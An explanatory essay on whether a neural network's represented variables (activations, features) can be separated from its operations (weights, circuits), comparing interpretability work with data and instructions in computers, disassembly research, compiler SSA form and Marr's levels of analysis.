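# Whether represented variables and performed operations can be separated in neural networks

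## What are the variables and the operations in a neural network?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units, each of which does a little arithmetic on the numbers it receives and passes on a single result. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, determines the rules the network follows. It adjusts the network's internal numbers, of which a large language model has billions, until the outputs are right on a great many examples. This leaves the network's makers with a working system but no explanation of how it works. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to provide that explanation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines it as the study of a network's inner computations to translate them into algorithms that people can understand, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes it as explaining a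 network's behaviour by its "internal representations and computations".

A neural network represents a variable when its internal numbers track that variable, such as whether a picture contains a curve or whether a passage is in French. It performs an operation when it computes some of those numbers from others. Researchers disagree about whether variables and operations are separate things that can be studied independently or the same thing described in two ways, and the answer affects what they should look for inside a trained network.

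### Units, weights and layers

A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a further number called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024), writes the total as z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b and the unit's output, or activation, as a = f(z). The simplest common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The textbook's sample unit has weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the total is 0.87, which a ReLU would leave unchanged. It would replace a total of −0.87 with 0.

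Units are arranged in layers, and in the simplest networks each layer takes its inputs only from the layer before it. A layer's activations form a vector h (a list of numbers) and its weights form a matrix W, so the layer computes h = f(Wx + b) from its input x. Each layer has its own weights. Without the nonlinearity f, two layers of weighted sums would reduce to a single weighted sum, so adding layers would not let the network compute anything new.

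That line contains two kinds of numbers. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay the same for every input, while the network computes new activations each time it processes an input. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published in the online interpretability research series Transformer Circuits Thread, calls weights a network's most natural "global" components because a weight gives the direct effect of one unit on another in every context where the two appear.

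### A network small enough to read

Exclusive-or is the function of two inputs, each 0 or 1, that gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that no single threshold unit can compute it. A threshold unit with inputs a and b outputs 1 when w₁a + w₂b + c is above zero, and 0 otherwise. To compute exclusive-or, it must output 0 on (0, 0), so c must be zero or less. It must also output 1 on (1, 0) and (0, 1), so w₁ + c and w₂ + c must both be above zero. Adding those two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + c is greater than −c, which is at least zero. The unit therefore outputs 1 on (1, 1), where it should output 0.

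One hidden layer, meaning a layer between input and output, removes the difficulty. Jurafsky and Martin give a solution that they credit to Goodfellow and colleagues:

h1 = ReLU(a + b)

h2 = ReLU(a + b − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

The textbook also applies a ReLU to the output, which changes nothing here because y is never negative. The network has only four possible inputs, so a table can show everything it does.

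| a | b | a + b | a + b − 1 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The variables are the columns of the table. The inputs are a and b, h1 counts how many of them are 1, h2 is 1 only when both are 1 (logical AND), and y is their exclusive-or. The operations compute the later values in each row from the earlier ones. They consist of the four weights of 1 into the hidden layer, the biases 0 and −1, the two ReLUs, and the output weights 1 and −2. They have no columns because they are the same in every row.

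The ReLU in h1 never changes its input, since a + b cannot be negative. The ReLU in h2 changes its input only on the first row, (0, 0), where it turns −1 into 0. Without it, y would be (a + b) − 2(a + b − 1), or 2 − (a + b), which gives 2 on that row instead of 0. The other three outputs would not change.

The hidden layer also discards some information. The second and third rows have the same pair (1, 0) in the columns h1 and h2, so nothing computed from the hidden layer can depend on which of the two inputs was the 1. Jurafsky and Martin say this merger makes the problem solvable, because once the two positive cases share a point, a straight line can separate them from the negative ones.

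### Features, circuits and crowded layers

A represented variable need not have its own unit. Subtracting h2 from h1 in the table gives 0, 1, 1, 1, which is inclusive-or. No unit holds that value, but it can be computed from the hidden layer, so researchers call it decodable. *Use and usability* (2026), a survey of what several sciences mean by "representation", describes the usual test for decodability, which is to train a simple reader, often a linear one, on the activations and see whether it recovers the quantity. One argument for using a simple reader is that it approximates what a later layer could extract. The survey also compares information in an unusable format to an encrypted file, which one could say represents its contents only for those who hold the key.

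The output y can be described in two ways. It equals h1 − 2h2, which is "the count minus twice AND", and this is the same as (h1 − h2) − h2, which is "inclusive-or minus AND". Both descriptions are correct, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described features as directions in the space of a layer's activations, and took them to be the fundamental units of neural networks. Each direction corresponds to a weighted sum of the layer's activations. Their clearest examples are the curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier. These units respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each prefers its own orientation, so that together they cover the full circle. The claim that features are directions is now called the linear representation hypothesis. A strong version of it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside*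 (2026) puts it, is that linear features are the best representation of all concepts.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds the word "feature" applied to several different objects, including directions and the nodes of circuits. Defining a feature as any function of the input is too broad. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), objects that a "car and cat detector" would then be as good a feature as a car detector, although it looks like an arbitrary mixture. For comparing variables with operations, the useful definition is a represented variable that someone treats as a unit of analysis, usually a direction. It also helps to distinguish between what *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls the vehicle and the content of a representation. In the small network, the vehicle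 is the number in h2, and the content is the fact that both inputs are 1.

A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. For example, InceptionV1 has a car detector whose weights from the previous layer make it respond more to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The window, wheel and car features form a circuit with those weights. The whole exclusive-or network is also a circuit.

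In the next layer of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found that the car feature no longer has its own unit and is spread over several units that mainly detect dogs. This is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced it deliberately by training a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when the features were active on most inputs. When each was rarely active, it stored more than two, which caused some interference between them that the ReLU partly filtered out. Superposition is one explanation of why single units in real networks often respond to unrelated things, like the InceptionV1 unit that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of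 cars.

Most language models are transformers, which handle a text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector for each. Each layer adds its output to this vector rather than replacing it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream. Layers read from the stream and write to it, but the stream does no processing itself, so it is about as close to pure storage as anything in a modern network. Many neurons have to share its dimensions. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a fifty-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one.

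### What "separable" might mean

These terms make the disagreement easier to state, but "separable" can still refer to several claims, and a person can accept one while rejecting another.

The mildest claim is that variables and operations are separable in description, meaning that one can say which is which in a given network. This looks trivial for the exclusive-or network, where the variables are the column headings and the operations are the coefficients and ReLUs in the formulas. But some cases are awkward. Jurafsky and Martin draw each bias as a weight on an extra unit whose activation is always 1, so a constant that belongs to the operations in one drawing becomes partly an activation in another. "AND" also names both the variable h2 and the operation that computes it from a and b.

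A stronger claim is that variables and operations are separable in variation, so that one can change while the other stays fixed. Replacing h2's formula with ReLU(2a + 2b − 3) changes its weights and bias, but h2 still comes out as 0, 0, 0, 1, and every other activation in the network stays the same. The two formulas differ only on inputs the network never receives, such as a = b = 0.75, where the original gives 0.5 and the replacement gives 0. Whether this counts as a new operation depends on whether "operation" means the weights themselves or the mapping they produce on the inputs that actually occur. By contrast, changing the output weight from −2 to −1 leaves h1 and h2 alone but turns y into inclusive-or, so both the operation and its result change.

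Variables can also change without changing the network's behavior. Elhage, Hume and colleagues imagine applying an invertible linear transformation to a network's word vectors and its inverse to the weights that follow. The numbers in the vectors change, but the function from input to output stays the same because the weights change along with the activations. A claim about separability in variation therefore has to specify whether the operations or the overall function is held constant, since the answer depends on which one is chosen.

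Separability in discovery is the question of whether an investigator could find a network's variables without first working out its operations, or the operations without first identifying the variables. A person who saw only the table could correctly name h1 and h2 without being able to tell which of the two formulas for h2 the network used. In the other direction, *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes a setting without activations, in which a language model receives another network's weights as text and cannot run that network. The paper likens this task to reading a program instead of watching a computation. Such reading is easy with three short formulas, but Olah doubts that it works in general, arguing that one can understand a parameter only by understanding the activations it connects.

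Identifying the variables does not guarantee that the operations can be identified too. The Transformer Circuits Thread note on interference weights reports that features that never interact on real data can still have large effective weights between them, because many features share a small residual stream. This keeps the computation hard to read even where the features are clear. The features themselves may also be misleading when they come from sparse autoencoders, which express a layer's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

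The claim that variables and operations can be discovered separately matters most in practice, because it affects how a laboratory should divide its effort. It does not follow from the claim that they can be described separately. A researcher can know that the weights are the operations and the activations are the variables without knowing what any of them does.

One of two competing views, the one-object view, holds that features and computations are the same thing under two descriptions, because in a layered network every feature is the output of a computation on earlier features. In InceptionV1, for example, Olah and colleagues describe every neuron as a weighted sum of neurons in the previous layer followed by a ReLU.

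The other view separates variables from operations, as a programmer separates data from instructions. Olah's comparison of networks with compiled programs treats activations as the data and parameters as the instructions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between the parameters and nonlinearities, which implement a network's mechanisms, and the activations, which interact with those mechanisms but are not themselves mechanisms.

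## How separate are data and instructions in ordinary software?

Programmers distinguish data from instructions when they write a program. The distinction is much less clear in the machine that runs the program, and some tools that translate programs for the machine deliberately drop it. Comparing activations to data and weights to instructions therefore depends on whether one means the program as it is written, translated or run.

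### One memory or two

*Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument* (Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann, 1946) set out the stored-program design that most computers still follow. The paper notes that a special-purpose machine's instructions are part of its structure, whereas an all-purpose machine has to store them. If each instruction is encoded as a number, one memory can hold both data and instructions, provided that the machine can "in some fashion distinguish a number from an order".

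In the design by Burks and colleagues, whether a word of memory is an instruction or a number depends on how the machine uses it. A part called the control fetches an instruction from location n, carries it out, and normally goes on to location n + 1. A word acts as an instruction if the control reaches it, and as a number if an instruction sends it to the arithmetic unit, and the same word can do both. Their example is interpolation, which estimates a value between the entries of a table. The program has to fetch the nearest entries, whose location depends on a number it has just computed. The design therefore includes an instruction that writes a computed location into another instruction, so the result of one calculation becomes part of the instructions for the next.

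A Harvard design has one memory for instructions and another for data. The name refers to the Harvard Mark I, a relay-based computer that read its instructions from punched tape and held its data in electromechanical counters, so it could not treat an instruction as data. Pawson (2022), in *The Myth of the Harvard Architecture*, argues that the label came decades after the machine and exaggerates the contrast. Most current processors combine the two designs, with separate small, fast stores for instructions and data that both draw on a single main memory.

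A simple layered network looks like a Harvard machine when it processes an input, because its weights stay fixed and no activation can overwrite them. It looks even more like the special-purpose machine that Burks and colleagues describe, with instructions built into its structure. But these comparisons hold only if the network itself is the machine. On the computer that runs the network, the instructions are a short program that multiplies and adds numbers in memory, and both the weights and the activations are data for that program.

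### What a published instruction set provides

Reverse engineers, who study programs without access to the source code, have a task similar to that of interpretability researchers. They start with a binary, the file of bytes that the processor executes, and try to recover the assembly code, a readable list of its instructions. The compiler that made the binary has usually removed the variables' names and types.

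Their one great advantage is that the processor's maker publishes its instruction set, a complete list of the operations the processor can perform and the bytes that encode each one. In the x86 family, used in most desktop computers, the byte C3 means "return from this routine". The seven bytes 48 C7 C0 2A 00 00 00 put the number 42 (2A in hexadecimal) into the register rax, one of the processor's few internal storage slots. These meanings are the same in every 64-bit x86 program, the usual kind on current computers. Magnus Myreen, Michael Gordon and Konrad Slind's decompiler, described on the University of Cambridge's *Decompilation into Logic* page, takes a formal model of the instruction set as a parameter, so they can adapt it to a different processor by supplying a different model.

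The instruction set does not determine where in a file the instructions begin. An x86 instruction can be 1 to 15 bytes long (*Evaluating Disassembly Errors With Only Binaries*, 2025), so starting one byte too early or too late can produce a different but valid reading. *Adding Compilation Metadata To Binaries To Make Disassembly Decidable* (Engel, Verbeek and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the bytes 2A C3, which together mean "subtract register bl from register al". In the example, 2A is data and the program jumps over it, so the processor executes only C3, the return instruction. The instruction set allows both readings, so choosing the right one requires knowing where the program jumps.

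Ordinary programs often have data among their instructions. Schwarz, Debray and Andrews, in *Disassembly of Executable Code Revisited*, name two common kinds, alignment bytes and jump tables. Alignment bytes are filler that makes the next piece of code start at a convenient address. A jump table lists the places a program may go next, and compilers often produce one when a programmer writes a choice among several cases. The 2026 paper by Engel and colleagues contains a routine with 36 bytes of instructions immediately followed by a 16-byte jump table. The table's two entries are −16 and −8, the distances from the table back to the code for each case. Nothing in the bytes marks where the instructions end and the table begins.

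### How well disassembly works

Disassemblers use two standard methods. Linear sweep decodes every instruction in order from the start of a region of code to the end. It misses little, but it decodes any data in the region as though it were code. Recursive descent starts at an address where the program is known to begin and follows the jumps and calls from there, decoding only what the program can reach. It has trouble with indirect jumps, whose destinations are numbers held in a register or in memory. In the example with 2A C3, the destination is easy to find because the previous instruction puts a constant into the register. In other programs, the destination could be the result of any calculation.

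In *SoK*, Pang, Yu and colleagues (2020) measured how often these methods go wrong. They examined the source code of nine open-source disassembly tools and ran those tools and two commercial ones on 3,788 binaries. They made the binaries by compiling well-known programs and libraries for Linux and Windows with three compilers at several optimization levels. They modified or configured the compilers and linkers to record where every instruction was. They then used these records to calculate each tool's precision (the share of the instructions it reported that were real) and recall (the share of the real instructions that it found).

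The table gives some of the results for Linux binaries compiled at optimization level O2. The recursive tools in it also use heuristics, which are rules of thumb that may be wrong.

| Tool | Method | Average precision | Average recall | Lowest precision | Lowest recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objdump | Linear sweep | 99.94% | 99.94% | 84.76% | 99.56% |
| Ghidra | Recursive descent | 99.99% | 94.90% | 99.68% | 51.31% |
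| Radare2 | Recursive descent | 99.99% | 78.80% | 99.29% | 8.55% |
| BAP | Recursive descent | 99.98% | 66.88% | 99.70% | 9.81% |
| Angr | Recursive descent, then linear sweep of the gaps | 99.99% | 99.98% | 99.79% | 99.23% |

Objdump did worst on OpenSSL, an encryption library whose hand-written assembly files contain a lot of data. Objdump reported much of that data as code. The recursive tools rarely made this mistake but often missed real instructions. Pang and colleagues found that recursive descent without heuristics missed 49.35% of the code on average. The most common heuristic, which looks for byte patterns that typically begin a function, raised coverage by 31.55%.

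These averages are good, and an earlier study was also optimistic. In *An In-Depth Analysis of Disassembly on Full-Scale x86/x64 Binaries* (2016), Andriesse, Chen and colleagues tested nine disassemblers on 981 binaries and concluded that researchers had overestimated how often data appears among instructions. Pang and colleagues reply that earlier work could overstate the accuracy of linear sweep because it left out many programs with such data. Both studies used the output of ordinary compilers, and Pang and colleagues excluded programs with deliberately disguised code. Even in these favorable conditions, a user cannot assume that a particular result is right. Schwarz and colleagues point out that disassemblers can produce wrong instructions without any sign of an error.

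### Why no method always works

The proof that no method can separate code from data in every program comes from *An approach to the problem of detranslation of computer programs* (Horspool and Marovac, 1980). It relies on the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this correctly for every program.

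No tool can always tell code from data, because such a tool would solve the halting problem, which is unsolvable. We could add a few bytes to the end of any program, in a place the processor reaches only if the program finishes. The bytes are code only if the processor eventually executes them, so we could use the tool to determine whether the program finishes by checking whether it classifies them as code.

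This argument counts bytes as code only if the processor can reach them. In *On The Decidability Of Disassembling Binaries*, Engel, Verbeek and Ravindran (2024) use five theorems, checked with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, to show that whether a program can always disassemble a binary correctly depends on how the result will be used. For debugging, it is enough to decode the bytes at every address both as an instruction and as data, without deciding which is right. A program can always do this correctly if the binary does not modify its own instructions. Decompilation is harder because it must allow whole sections of the program to be moved. For this, the binary must also never read its instructions as data, jump into the middle of an instruction or depend on where it sits in memory. Even then, the disassembler must be given the possible targets of indirect jumps.

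The 2026 paper by Engel and colleagues defines "code" differently, as the bytes that the compiler generated as instructions. The compiler discards this information, so they save it in the binary, in a form about 17% of the size of the standard debugging information. Using this record, they disassembled and recompiled a set of C and C++ programs, which behaved as before.

Neural networks avoid the original problem of telling instructions from data. A network's files identify its weights, and a simple layered network performs the same fixed sequence of multiplications and additions on every input, so the calculation always ends. However, saving a record that would otherwise be discarded can't help with networks, because no one decides during training what a particular weight is for. Interpretability researchers know exactly where a network's instructions are but still have to work out what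 they do.

### Variables that are also instructions

Compilers first translate the text a programmer writes into an intermediate form that is easier to analyze and improve. Many use static single assignment, or SSA, in which exactly one instruction sets each variable. Lecture slides from Northwestern University give the example of a program that sets v to 5, prints it, sets v to 42 and prints it again. In SSA form, v becomes two variables, v1 and v2. The word "static" refers to the text of the program. An instruction inside a loop may run many times and give its variable a new value each time, but it is still the only instruction that sets that variable.

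Here is a four-line program with inputs a and b:

t = a + b

u = a × b

t = t × t

r = t − u

The third line changes t, so "t" refers to one number before that line and another after it. The SSA version gives each number its own name:

t1 = add a, b

u1 = mul a, b

t2 = mul t1, t1

r1 = sub t2, u1

If a is 2 and b is 3, then t1 is 5, u1 is 6, t2 is 25 and r1 is 19.

The program can now be drawn as a graph with six nodes. Two of them, a and b, are inputs and have no arrows coming in. Each has one arrow to t1 and one to u1. Two arrows run from t1 to t2, because t2 is t1 multiplied by itself. One arrow runs from each of t2 and u1 to r1. The graph only partly fixes the order of the lines. The instruction for u1 could come first or third without changing anything, since it only has to come before r1.

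Each of the four remaining nodes has both a variable's name and an operation, and there is no need to draw them separately. LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, works this way. According to its programmer's manual, LLVM does not distinguish a variable in SSA form from the instruction that computes it, and in LLVM's code an instruction is a kind of value. A later instruction that uses t1 points directly to the add instruction rather than looking up a stored variable, and the name t1 is only a label for readers. Under LLVM's language reference, an instruction that defines x as 1 plus x is invalid because x would depend on itself.

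This is close to the one-object view of neural networks. A layered network already has the form of an SSA program, since each activation has one formula, which uses only activations from earlier layers. Every layer of a transformer adds to the same running vector, the residual stream. Renaming the stream after each layer, as with t, makes each version a separate variable, equal to the previous one plus a layer's output.

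LLVM only partly supports the one-object view. Some of its values, such as constants and function inputs, are not the result of any instruction, and some instructions, such as the one that stores a number in memory, produce no value. The view also relies on a narrow meaning of "variable". Suppose one instruction computes x × 2 and another computes x + x. For whole numbers the results always agree, but LLVM represents them as two values because they are two instructions. A compiler can then replace every use of the first with the second without affecting the rest of the program. So a variable can be separated from its operation if "variable" means a quantity, since different operations can compute the same quantity, but not if it means a node in the graph. Researchers who look for features in a network are usually looking for a quantity, such as whether a picture contains a curve.

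LLVM's designers also chose to treat a variable and the instruction that computes it as the same thing for convenience. The manual recommends this because it simplifies the representation and makes programs easier to manipulate. Engineers can do without the distinction when describing a program they already have in full, but someone who has found the variables of an unknown program may still not have found its operations.

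### Kinds of operation and single uses

In the four-line program, mul appears twice, once to make u1 and once to make t2. The two nodes have different inputs and results but perform the same kind of operation. LLVM records each instruction's kind, called its opcode, separately from its inputs, called operands. A reference sheet from Software Performance Engineering gives the general form of an instruction as a name, then an opcode, then the operands.

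Although the variable t2 and this particular multiplication are one object in LLVM, multiplication itself is not tied to any variable. Someone can learn what mul does without seeing the program, and then recognize it wherever it occurs. Programmers can add to the list of operations by defining functions. A programmer can write one function for squaring a number and use it on t1 and a hundred other variables, and correcting a mistake in the definition corrects every use.

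A network's closest equivalent to a list of opcodes is the arithmetic its units perform, which is multiplication, addition and a nonlinear function such as the ReLU. This list is as well documented as any processor's, but readers can learn much less from it about what a given network does. LLVM has separate opcodes for the logical operations "and", "or" and "xor" (exclusive-or), so a reader can tell from the opcode which of them a program uses. In the small exclusive-or network, the unit that counts the active inputs and the unit that detects when both inputs are active both compute a ReLU of a weighted sum, with the same weights and different biases.

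Which operations are built into a machine is partly an engineering choice. Burks and colleagues wrote that the elementary operations are those "wired into the machine", and that a designer could leave out multiplication and have programs do it by repeated addition. The choice was a compromise between speed and cost. A disassembled program for a machine without built-in multiplication would contain no "multiply" instruction, and a reader would have to recognize the loops of additions as multiplications.

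Someone studying a network is in much the same position. If networks have operations comparable to "multiply" or "square", these are patterns in the weights, and they aren't named in the list of units or the file of weights. InceptionV1's curve detectors all do the same thing at different angles, but each has its own weights, and researchers had to notice the resemblance themselves. The main exception is weight sharing, where a designer makes the network apply one set of weights in many places, much as a programmer calls one function many times. Without weight sharing, a network that needs the same operation for two pairs of variables generally needs two sets of weights, which may not look alike.

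## Why did Marr put representation and algorithm on the same level?

Neuroscientists have no published instruction set to work from either. By the early 1970s, physiologists recording from single neurons had found cells that respond to edges, small moving dark spots and hands. David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, came to think that these discoveries explained little, because someone can know that a hand detector exists without knowing how to build one. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of his book *Vision* (1982), he argued that people must understand an information-processing device at three levels to understand it completely. Representation and algorithm share the middle level and are close to what interpretability researchers now call variables and operations.

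### The three levels of a cash register

The top level, computational theory, covers what a device computes and why. A supermarket cash register adds prices rather than multiplying them because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and so should buying an item and then returning it. The total should not depend on the order of the goods, or on whether the shopper pays for them in two separate piles. Marr took these rules to define addition, and they hold however the machine represents numbers.

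The middle level covers how the device does this, which means choosing a representation for the input and output and an algorithm that turns one into the other. Cash registers usually use decimal digits and add the rightmost digits first, carrying when a sum exceeds 9. The bottom level, hardware implementation, is the physical machine. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm that the cash register carries out with transistors. Marr also mentions a computer built from a wooden Tinkertoy construction set that plays tic-tac-toe using the standard algorithm, which never loses.

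Marr defined a representation as a formal scheme for making certain kinds of information explicit, along with the rules for applying it. The decimal system is a representation, and the numeral 37 is its description of the number thirty-seven. In a neural network, the closest thing to a description is a layer's activation vector for one input. The representation would be the scheme by which vectors in that layer stand for things.

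A process, in Marr's sense, maps one representation to another. The input and output can use the same kind of representation, as in addition, or different kinds, as in the Fourier transform, which takes a signal described moment by moment and describes it by its frequencies. A process therefore needs representations for its input and output, but a representation can be defined without naming any process that uses it. The definition of decimal notation does include a rule for writing numbers as sums of multiples of powers of ten, but that rule only determines which string of digits is correct, and there are several ways to find that string.

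### One number in three notations

Marr used numerals to show why the choice of representation matters. Every notation makes some information explicit and other information harder to see. In decimal, it is easy to see that 1000 is a power of 10 but hard to see that 1024 is a power of 2. Binary reverses this, because 1000 becomes 1111101000 and 1024 becomes a 1 followed by ten zeros. Marr added that arithmetic, especially multiplication, is hard in Roman numerals.

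Testing whether a number is even and multiplying it by twelve show the same trade-off in more detail.

| Notation | Thirty-seven | Is it even? | Multiply it by twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal | 37 | See whether the last digit is 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 | Add 74 and 370 |
| Binary | 100101 | See whether the last digit is 0 | Add 10010100 and 100101000 |
| Roman | XXXVII | Count the I's and V's and see whether the count is even | Multiply symbol by symbol, pool the results and exchange |

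A Roman numeral is even if it contains an even number of I's and V's in total, because those are the only symbols that stand for odd numbers. XXXVII has three, so it is odd, and XIV has two, so it is even. Counting them is slightly slower than checking the last digit of an Arabic numeral.

Multiplication shows the difference between the notations more clearly. To multiply 37 by 12 in decimal, we multiply 37 by 2 using a memorized table of one-digit products, write 37 with a zero after it, and add the two to get 444. In binary, 37 is 100101 and 12 is 1100, or eight plus four. Each digit is 0 or 1, so we need no table. We write 100101 once with two zeros after it and once with three, and add.

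Roman numerals have no places, so there is nowhere to put a zero. To multiply XXXVII by XII, we can first multiply XXXVII by X, which turns each X into C, the V into L and each I into X, giving CCCLXX. We then add two more copies of XXXVII for the two I's in XII. Together these give three C's, one L, eight X's, two V's and four I's. We exchange the two V's for an X, five of the X's for an L and the two L's for a C. That leaves four each of C, X and I, usually written CDXLIV. Larger numbers are harder to multiply, because many products of two symbols are not single symbols. For example, V times V is XXV.

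Marr made three remarks about the middle level. First, there is usually a wide choice of representation, as the three notations show. Second, the choice of algorithm often depends "rather critically" on the representation. Writing a zero at the end of a number multiplies it by ten in decimal and by two in binary, but Roman numerals have no zero. Third, one representation often allows several algorithms. In decimal we could also multiply 37 by 12 by adding up twelve 37s, which takes longer but requires no table of products. Marr notes that one algorithm may be more efficient and another more robust, and that the hardware may suit one better than another.

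The word "often" in the remark about dependence matters because an algorithm described coarsely enough can carry over from one representation to another. Adding up twelve copies of a number, for example, works in all three notations, provided that we can add in each of them. An algorithm described as a series of moves with written symbols usually does not carry over. How much an operation depends on its variables is therefore partly a matter of how finely we describe the operation.

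### Neither independent nor identical

Representation and algorithm are two choices, and making one limits the other. Someone who chooses decimal notation can still multiply by long multiplication or by repeated addition. But some algorithms depend on the notation, and writing extra zeros to multiply by powers of ten fails on Roman numerals. Marr's account therefore supports neither the view that representation and algorithm are one object nor the view that they are fully separate.

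Marr grouped them because a process cannot run until someone has chosen a representation for whatever it manipulates, so an explanation of how a device works has to include both. Earlier, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Marr (1977) had divided the solution of a problem into only two parts, a theory of what is to be computed and why, and algorithms for computing it. Representations were not a separate part, and his examples of clean theories included two representations, the primal sketch, which describes the intensity changes in an image, and the generalized cylinder, which describes solid shapes. The later pairing looks more like a decision about how to organize explanations than a discovery that representation and algorithm cannot be separated.

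Marr also thought that experiments on people could provide evidence about both the representation and the algorithm. He argued that algorithms can be told apart by how they fail when pushed to their limits. He and Tomaso Poggio proposed two algorithms for matching the images from the two eyes, both based on the same computational theory. Evidence from human perception counted against the first and supported the second. As evidence about representation, he cited work by Stevens on how people judge the slope of a surface. Their errors were about the same size over a wide range of slopes, so Stevens inferred that the visual system represents slope by angles rather than by their sines, cosines or tangents.

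Stevens's inference from equal errors to a representation of angles assumes that the process turning the represented quantity into a judgment does not itself distort the errors. In 1978, the psychologist John Anderson proved a general version of this problem, showing that a change of process can compensate for a change of representation.

In a later chapter of *Vision*, *In Defense of the Approach*, Marr converses with an imaginary objector, who brings up a design in which representation and procedure are the same thing. In Terry Winograd's 1972 language program, terms such as "pick up" and "block" were small programs, and the system handled a request to pick up a block by running them. Marr replied that this "procedural representation" was an implementation mechanism, not a representation. He said that defining a representation requires specifying its basic elements and how they combine,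 so that people can ask what it can express. Winograd's basic elements were just those of the programming language.

Marr considered it meaningless to ask what procedures can and cannot express, because a programmer can use them to implement any representation. He thought that the choice of what to make explicit belongs to the representation and does not depend on the mechanism that implements it, which goes against the one-object view. Knowledge that exists only in what a procedure does, which is close to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls tacit representation, would not meet Marr's strict standard for representation.

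The objector also asks whether the levels are really independent, and Marr answers, "Not really". He says the computational theory is fairly independent because the task alone determines it. The algorithm depends heavily on that theory and also on the hardware, since brains may be better suited to parallel algorithms and digital computers to serial ones. He grants that the hardware can also affect which theory is relevant. For example, if neurons have no easy way to carry out the best method of judging shape from shading, people would have to rely on a cruder one.

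That exchange is about the relation between levels, which Marr describes in his first chapter as "coupled, but only loosely". Within the middle level, the algorithm depends more closely on the representation than the levels depend on each other. Assigning features to one of Marr's levels and circuits to another therefore suggests that they are less closely connected than representation and algorithm are in his scheme.

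### Features, circuits and weights

Davies and Khakzar (2024) point out in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that any trained network can be described at Marr's middle level by calling its activation vectors the representations and its whole computation from input to output the algorithm. Because this description fits every network, it doesn't explain how any of them works. They propose dividing the work at this level into semantic interpretation, which is finding which properties the activations represent, and algorithmic interpretation, which is finding which operations the network performs on them. They then consider combining the two in a single diagram with representations as nodes and operations as edges, but note that researchers had so far managed this only for toy models or for one layer at a time.

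Other writers assign the same objects to different levels. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) puts features at the middle level and circuits below them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) treats features as the variables of the network's algorithm and multiplication by the weights as its implementation. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) assigns nearly everything inside the network to implementation and studies the algorithmic level through behavior, such as a model's pattern of errors.

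| Source | Features | Circuits | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davies and Khakzar | Middle level, as representations | Middle level, as operations | Middle level, as parts of circuits |
| He and colleagues | Middle level | Implementation | Implementation |
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | Middle level, as variables | Not placed by name, but computations on features are at the middle level | Implementation, along with the hardware |
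| Ku and colleagues | Implementation | Implementation | Implementation |

The weights are the hardest part of a neural network to assign to one of Marr's levels. Marr's examples of implementation, such as transistors and Tinkertoys, are things one can replace without affecting the algorithm. Working through the small exclusive-or network on paper instead of running it on a chip leaves the algorithm unchanged, but changing the network's output weight from −2 to −1 makes it compute inclusive-or. By this test, the weights can't be implementation in the sense that the chip is.

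But some changes to the weights look like changes of implementation. The two formulas for h2 in the same network, ReLU(a + b − 1) and ReLU(2a + 2b − 3), give identical activations on all four inputs. One could call these two algorithms for the same representation, or two implementations of "and". Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful to a network if, on a chosen set of inputs, the intermediate activations it gives closely match the network's own at each layer. Both formulas meet this criterion equally well, so the difference between them falls below the algorithmic level. The test is stricter than comparing final outputs, but it checks the operations only through the variables they produce.

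Ku and colleagues say that neural networks "blur the line between the algorithmic and implementation levels", and the weights are a good example. Dividing the implementation level would help. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, splits it into three. For a network, it may be enough to separate the weights from the hardware that stores and multiplies them.

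A network's weights have much the same status as machine code. Marr remarked in *In Defense of the Approach* that reading a machine-language program one instruction at a time does not help anyone understand the fast Fourier transform it computes, although the instructions are all the program contains. A network's weights and architecture likewise determine its algorithm completely but are a very poor description of it.

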